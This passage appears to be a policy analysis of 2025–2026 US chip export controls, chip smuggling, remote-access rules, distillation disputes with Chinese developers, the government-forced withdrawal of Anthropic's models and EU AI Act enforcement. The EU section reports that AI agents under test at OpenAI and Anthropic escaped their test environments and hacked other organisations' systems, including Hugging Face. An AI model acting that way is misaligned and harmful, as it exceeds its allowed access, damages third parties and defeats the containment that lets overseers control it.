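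China had made no promise about its AI development in return. Selling access is hard to reconcile with the claim that these chips endanger American security. It also shows other governments that the controls are negotiable, which makes them less willing to bear the cost of adopting similar ones.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have supplied China with chips throughout this period. In a CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on court cases, press reports and resellers' advertisements.

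The middle estimate would be enough chips for dozens of clusters as large as the one DeepSeek used for V3. Individual cases have also become large. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Its members had bought the chips through a front company and relabeled them with an invented brand.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

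Huawei got around the restrictions on fabrication. In 2024 TSMC discovered that processors it had made for another Chinese customer, Sophgo, matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. Researchers at CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million such processors. That may be more than SMIC could have made for Huawei in the same period.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to prevent a repeat. Foundries and packagers must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the customer or a trusted packager shows otherwise. This puts the burden of compliance on a few large companies, which have far more to lose from breaking the rule than a reseller in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur does.

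### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model without bringing chips into China by renting a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia, uploading its data and downloading the trained model. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta through an Indonesian telecommunications company. The arrangement appeared to be legal, since the Indonesian company owned the chips.

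Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new part of the regulations in January 2025. Four months later the bureau announced that it would not enforce that rule, so exporters had reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not settle the question until May 31, 2026, when it issued guidance stating that the licence requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy high-end chips. Nobody has published a reliable total for compute obtained this way, or for compute rented from others. Any estimate of the compute available to Chinese developers should include both, but figures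 for data centres inside China omit them.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026 the United States began to restrict the rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based, or has a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides each application on its merits. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so a data centre that later takes on such a customer must apply for a licence. Existing suppliers have until February 17, 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions".

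Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million on the performance scale, added up over all the chips a customer can use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is reached at

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is about 330 of Nvidia's B200s, which score 36,000 each. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, whose processors are as fast as the H100's, would have been 2.7 times the limit. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. A customer could still stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected operators, although training one large model that way would be slow and awkward.

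The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less dangerous. But a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next, so the exemption works only to the extent that the operator knows what its customers are running.

Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will be diverted. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the American export control system. The United States is threatening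 third countries as it threatened banks that dealt with Iran, with access to chips for those countries' data centres as its leverage.

The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. Morrison Foerster finds some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge attempts to punish them for those rentals.

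### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore unit

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese games business, became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it smuggled chips to China and who really owns it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. The department's agents inspected Megaspeed at about the same time, but the department did not blacklist it at the time.

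The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Huang resigned from Nvidia over personal conduct that included a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspected the executive of spying for China, which Beijing denied. On November 17 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an update on an open investigation, which is unusual. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, and the Commerce Department announced the listing within hours.

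The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added seven companies to its Entity List: Megaspeed International, PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed Thailand, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. The official text, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), gives the reason as a "significant risk" of diversion, but contains no finding that any diversion took place. The bureau will review licence applications for all seven with a presumption of denial.

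Apex's owner, the Chinese technology company Alibaba, called the listing "erroneous", denied diverting chips and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. A listing based on risk lets the government act before it can prove a crime, which is useful against smugglers who can move quickly, but it also gives an innocent company very little to refute.

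The government listed Megaspeed seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it, although departments other than Commerce had pressed for the listing. President Trump explained the delay by saying that his commerce secretary had been careful not to upset China. The delay gave Megaspeed's customers and suppliers plenty of time to make other arrangements.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would block any chip sales, because it lacked the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods. The footnote matters because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. The bureau replied that its general rules already cover every advanced AI chip, according to *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* (Pereira, 2026). The bureau seems to have the better argument, since the November rule, according to Morrison Foerster,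 kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. However, no court has tested the argument yet.

Congress may soon act as well. In late November, bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were on course to become part of the annual defence legislation. OpenAI and other American developers supported the bills.

### Effects on Chinese developers

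The remote-access rule had one visible effect within days. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot's attempt to rent the chips abroad suggests that it could not easily replace them, though it may yet find another supplier.

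Reuters has reported delays at the Beijing developers Moonshot and Z.AI. It separately found that safeguards against distillation had contributed to Chinese developers' difficulties, so the delays can't all be attributed to the chip controls.

Chinese developers have complained about a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. These statements are better evidence than most because a company gains little by advertising a weakness, though it might hope for government help.

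Yet Chinese models remain close to the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

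A three-month gap looks like failure for a policy that has run for four years, but some simple arithmetic shows how a large shortage of chips can produce a short delay. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as a rival, and that better methods and additional chips together multiply what the rival can do by g each year. The rival reaches the leader's present level after t years, where

g^t = R, or t = ln R / ln g

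In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and China about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), so R was about 5. A given shortage of compute causes a shorter delay when the field advances faster. With illustrative values of 3 and 6 for g, the delay is 18 months and 11 months respectively.

The measured gap is shorter than either. With g at 6, a delay of three months would mean an R of only about 1.6. Part of the difference is probably compute that the count missed because Chinese companies rented it abroad or smuggled in the chips. Chinese developers also learn from published research and, through distillation, from American models, so they don't have to make every advance themselves. Test scores also understate the effect of a chip shortage, because they measure how good a model is but not how many customers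 its developer can serve. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand consumed most of his team's compute and left little for research.

### Progress in Chinese chipmaking

SMIC surprised American officials in 2023 by making a 7-nanometre-class processor for a Huawei phone. The technology was two generations behind TSMC's best at the time, but SMIC made the chip without EUV machines, by exposing each layer several times with older ones. Each extra exposure takes time and ruins more chips. By late 2025 SMIC was using a more advanced version of the method for another Huawei phone.

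AI chips are harder to make in large numbers than phone processors because they are much bigger, and a single flaw can spoil one. In June 2025 the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had a reason to play down Huawei's capacity, but Huawei's continued reliance on processors from TSMC also suggested that its capacity was limited. The software for Huawei's chips was another obstacle. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, failed and went back to Nvidia's.

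In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, controls on lithography will have kept China from making chips with EUV for more than a decade after the Dutch first withheld a machine in 2019.

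### Do the controls bind or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers would not smuggle and rent Nvidia's chips, at considerable cost and legal risk, if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful. They see these workarounds as a reason to enforce the rules better, and they think the loosening of January 2026 gave away a growing advantage.

Huang has made the opposite case for years. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, which were slower and came with unfamiliar software. The controls gave Huawei customers, whose money and bug reports help it improve its chips. Huang has an interest in selling to China, but the mechanism is plausible and fits what sanctioned countries have done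 in other fields.

Beijing's behaviour supports him to some extent. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, and that September they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. By turning away legal supplies, Beijing put independence from American suppliers ahead of having more compute now. But it had wanted that independence long before 2022. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and adopted its plan to make most of its own chips in 2015, so the controls accelerated an existing policy.

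Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. Banning exports of finished chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, while banning exports of lithography machines and memory limits how many substitutes China can make. The United States has been least consistent in controlling chips, and it and its allies have been steadier in controlling the machines. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have substantially reduced the compute available to Chinese developers but only slightly reduced the quality of their best models. It also suggests that the effect will weaken once China can make advanced chips in quantity, which probably depends more on lithography and memory than on chip design.

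### China's counter-controls

China has chokepoints of its own. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after the American controls on memory. It also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it required licences to export seven of them. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop production for lack of magnets.

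In September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. China answered in October with its broadest export controls yet. Like the US foreign direct product rule, they would have covered goods made abroad, in this case those containing as little as 0.1% by value of certain Chinese rare earths. They would also have introduced case-by-case review of exports destined for advanced chipmaking. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

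The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) has since extended the American suspension to January 10, 2027. As a result, blacklisting a company does not automatically cover its subsidiaries, so officials must find and name each one, as they did with Megaspeed's. China obtained this gap in American enforcement by threatening to withhold something American industry needed. Few other targets could do the same. Iran had to go to war to try it with oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

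On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on AI itself, covering 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad but not serving foreign users through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and would give open-source exports simpler licences. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

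The list is a draft, but until the final version takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). For now the rules have little effect on American developers, who can still download China's published models. The effect would be greater if Chinese models took the lead, or if Beijing used the licences to stop its companies from publishing their best models.

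## AI companies under government pressure in 2026

The chip controls apply to Chinese developers regardless of their conduct. In 2026 governments also began to press individual AI companies over specific conduct, and they moved much faster against companies within their reach. The United States spent most of the year threatening Chinese developers over distillation, but by mid-November it had sanctioned none of them for it. In June it forced an American developer, Anthropic, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again within three weeks. No international agreement covers any of this conduct, so each government was enforcing its own law or policy.

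### The accusations against Chinese developers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, is common and legal. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which describe the practice in detail. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to further train an Alibaba model. A model trained this way picks up only selected skills from the stronger model, and its developer still needs chips.

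American companies object when competitors use their models' answers to develop rival models. OpenAI's terms restrict the practice, and Anthropic's require permission. In February 2026 both companies and Google reported large campaigns to extract their models' abilities. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which it said had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges.

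DeepSeek has denied some of its critics' allegations. Its researchers told the referees of a 2025 paper in *Nature* that their R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its training data came from the web and would have included some AI-generated text. The denial covers only R1 and OpenAI's models, not the exchanges with Claude.

How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is also in dispute. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Most of the public evidence comes from American companies that compete with the accused developers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public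 record does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer.

*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3. Anthropic had made Fable 5 generally available only about six weeks earlier, on June 9. That may have been enough time, since developers can add another model's answers late in training, but most of Kimi K3's abilities probably came from elsewhere. American and British government testers also found Kimi K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of the leading models, so if Moonshot did copy Fable, it copied only some of its abilities.

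### A year of threats

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American developers, help them improve their defences and "explore a range of measures" against the offenders. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

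China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China attached great importance to intellectual property.

In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who described the exchange to Reuters. That reply was milder than China's public replies and suggests that the two governments disagree mainly about whether distillation is theft.

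The administration had to define unacceptable distillation, because American companies also distil models and build on Chinese ones. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that its latest product was based on a model Moonshot had published. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that in July Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, but said that large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing American technology was unacceptable. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that if Chinese firms crossed into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

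In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA described the Chinese campaigns as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026). In October the government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. The order took some customers away from Chinese developers, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted in mid-October that the United States had not put any developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation.

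### The bill to list and sanction offenders

Congress has been working on a more formal procedure. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, sponsored by Representative Bill Huizenga. He offered it again in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The June text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, sets out these steps:

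| Step | Deadline after enactment | Does the government have a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess which foreign entities have extracted American models' abilities, and who supplied the accounts | 180 days | No |
| Report to Congress, with yearly updates for three years | 210 days | No |
| Publish a list of attackers | None | No |
| Vote on adding offenders to the Entity List | 210 days | It must vote, but may vote either way |
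| Freeze offenders' assets | None | Yes |

The vote on the Entity List covers only attacks made after the first assessment is complete. A company that stopped by then would avoid the vote, but the government could still name it publicly and freeze its assets for earlier attacks. The cutoff is sensible because the threat of a penalty can only influence future conduct.

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised use of a closed model to train or improve another one. It covers anyone who gets past access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern and volume of questions, or from their timing relative to another model's development.

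Because a breach of the terms is enough, the companies that write those terms would partly decide which conduct can lead to government sanctions. A project like the one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University could count as an attack today, even if the researchers published everything they did. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports action against large-scale extraction but wants the bill changed to avoid discouraging legitimate research. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary use to looking for needles in an enormous haystack. Cloud providers have also complained about the work of checking their customers.

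In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill would have a federal standards agency develop guidance on defending against distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

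### The listing of DeepSeek that officials approved and withheld

A required vote may change less than the bill's sponsors hope. In 2025 an American interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters report from June relayed in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

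American officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, so the withheld listing was not originally a penalty for distillation. But withholding it weakened the later threats. When Bessent spoke of Entity List designations in July, Chinese developers had known for a month that the government was withholding a large batch of them. They had good reason to think that p, the chance of sanctions in the earlier model, was low.

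Just Security defends leaving such decisions to the president, who can bargain by delaying sanctions or offering to drop them, while automatic penalties leave no room for a deal. The American nuclear laws of the 1970s instead made sanctions the default. Discretion helps a government whose targets already believe its threats, but the record on DeepSeek gives Chinese developers little reason to believe American threats.

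They may also doubt that a listing would hurt much. The United States put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025, under its other name, Zhipu AI, for helping to modernise China's military. Z.AI has kept releasing models, including GLM-5.4 in November 2026. A listing would still hurt DeepSeek or Moonshot, because it could close off the Nvidia chips that the United States has allowed Chinese companies to apply for since January. An asset freeze would hurt them more, by making banks and foreign cloud companies wary of them. It would also be riskier for the country imposing it, since China could again restrict exports of rare earths.

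### Whether the distillation stopped

Public evidence suggests that distillation continued after the White House memo. In October, six months after the memo, Anthropic reported further industrial-scale attempts to distil its models. Documents that Reuters reviewed in November show the practice spreading from university experiments into ordinary industrial use in China. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, although its documents contain no instruction to distil American models in particular.

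The threats may still have had an effect. A developer that quietly stopped would leave no public trace, and the documents mix permitted distillation with the kind the United States objects to. But the only measures with a reported effect are technical safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were partly responsible for the delay to Z.AI's next large model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They lower s, the chance that distillation succeeds, whether or not a Chinese developer believes the Treasury secretary.

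### Sanctions over stolen Google secrets

The United States sanctioned Chinese AI companies in October, but for a different reason. Linwei Ding founded a company called Shanghai Zhisuan Technology while he was an engineer at Google. Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing Google's AI trade secrets, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage counts, a ruling that prosecutors have appealed, and sentenced him to a year in prison.

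On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The four were MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Zhisuan was a small start-up whose founder had already been convicted, so the penalties on its backers probably matter more than those on Zhisuan itself, as a warning to other investors.

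The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law from January 2023. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law applies to foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that is likely to threaten national security, foreign policy or the economy. It also covers those who gave significant financial or technical support to the theft, companies they control, and their chief executives and board members.

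The president must impose at least five of twelve penalties on a company that meets the test. The penalties include freezing its American property and barring its banking and foreign exchange transactions. Others stop Americans from investing in it, limit its loans from American banks, exclude it from federal contracts, put it on the Entity List or bar its executives from the United States.

The first case under the law, in February 2026, concerned hacking tools rather than AI models. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, had stolen eight components of such tools and sold them for cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg. He received 87 months in prison. The State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner and a related company in the United Arab Emirates. It froze the two companies' property and forbade Americans to invest in them, to handle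 banking or currency transactions for them, or to lend them more than $10 million.

In both cases the penalties were for an insider's theft of secret files, not for distillation or unsafe AI development. The law would be hard to apply to distillation, because a trade secret has to be secret and a model's answers go to any customer who asks. Just Security considers it unsettled whether answers collected on a large scale could qualify as trade secrets, so it recommends other sanctions laws.

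China's commerce ministry called the October sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry also condemned the order to federal agencies but urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' dialogue on AI.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The American government had far more power over developers at home than abroad. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their introduction.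 Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

An export control can take a product off the domestic market. A company that sells access to a model online has customers in many countries, and export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. If the government requires a licence for such a model, the company would have to establish every user's nationality before giving anyone access. Switching the model off for everyone can be the only quick way to comply.

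### The European Union's powers

The European Union can put pressure on American developers through access to its market. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now inspect a model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

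The European Commission's first reported targets are Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both disclosed that AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both developers how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

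Some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory but is harder to defend once a test has damaged someone else's systems. Under the act's preamble, providers of the riskiest models should also manage risks throughout a model's life. The EU's courts may have to settle the question, since they can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

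### Why governments moved faster against companies in reach

The cases moved at very different speeds.

| Case | Starting point | What had happened since |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, support for China's military | Committee approved a listing in 2025 | No listing by mid-November 2026 |
| Moonshot, distillation | White House accusation, July 2026 | Threats but no sanctions by mid-November |
| Companies linked to Ding | Charges against Ding, 2024 | Sanctions in October 2026 |
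| Anthropic's two models | Executive order, June 2026 | Withdrawal on June 12, return on July 1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in the EU | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | Questions by October, investigations planned for December |

Anthropic could hardly have refused. Its offices, managers and bank accounts are in the United States, and deliberately breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. It also ran the models as an online service, so it could withdraw them without recovering anything from its customers. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, because people who have downloaded an open-weight model keep their copies.

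Compliance with the demand on Anthropic was also easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company is offering a model. Evidence of distillation, by contrast, is in the logs of the company that complains about it. No foreign government was likely to retaliate on Anthropic's behalf, whereas fear of China's reaction held back the listing of DeepSeek.

The EU's position is in between. OpenAI and Anthropic want its customers, but the United States may protect them. The American government has already punished Europeans for regulating American technology companies. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country. The Commission also has to hear a company's defence before fining it. It has taken about four months since gaining its new powers to come close to opening formal investigations,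 which is quick for a regulator but much slower than the Commerce Department.

### Objections to the American method

The Commerce Department moved quickly in large part because it had to take few procedural steps, which is also the main complaint against it. The legal basis is open to challenge. Congress wrote export law to control goods, software and technology going to foreigners, and the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise cloud companies that letting foreign customers use software on an American server was not an export of that software. An order that in effect removes a model from sale to Americans stretches the law further, and is hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement.

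Some members of Congress want to give the government explicit power to block or restrict AI models. A House bill unveiled in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models, and would also impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bills do not prove that the June action was unlawful, since legislators often write into law powers that an administration already claims. A statute could, however, define what makes a model unsafe and give its developer a right of appeal.

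Secrecy makes the legal problem worse. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There is good reason to keep some test results secret, because a detailed account of what a model can attack would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the standard a model has to meet or the steps for getting a decision reversed. Unless these are public, other developers can't learn from Anthropic's case what to do differently.

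The government could also use such a power arbitrarily. It forced Anthropic to withdraw models but only asked OpenAI to limit a release. The models may have differed enough to justify this, but outsiders cannot check, and an administration could use the same discretion to favour one company or punish another for criticising it. The administration's defenders can fairly answer that a dangerous model may do harm before a regulator finishes a hearing, and that Anthropic lost only nineteen days. That is a good argument for a short emergency order, followed by an explanation and a review.

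Customers can partly protect themselves against sudden withdrawals by switching to a model that no government can turn off. Axios reports that American companies were already choosing Kimi more often in July because it was cheaper. If Washington withdraws American models without warning, these companies will have another reason to choose it.

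## The penalties written into draft AI agreements

In every AI case so far, a government was enforcing its own law or policy. Governments have signed international texts on AI, but none of the main ones sets a penalty for a state that trains a dangerous model. Such penalties appear only in drafts by researchers and campaigners, which no government has adopted.

### What governments have agreed so far

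In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which promised cooperation on the risks of the most capable models. The Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since 2024, binds the states that ratify it to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI, but its main international check is a requirement that they report to the other members.

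Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the more recent Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory that ignored the call would risk only some embarrassment.

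Two appeals for something firmer followed that month. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but does not list penalties.

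In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that such efforts can affect the leading developers, because the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power resists. He may be right about the next few years, but weak agreements sometimes lead to strong ones. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the Vienna Convention of 1985 imposed no binding cuts in gases that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, which included a trade ban, followed two years later.

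### Four drafts

Two of the four drafts discussed here date from 2023. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify states. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed limiting the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

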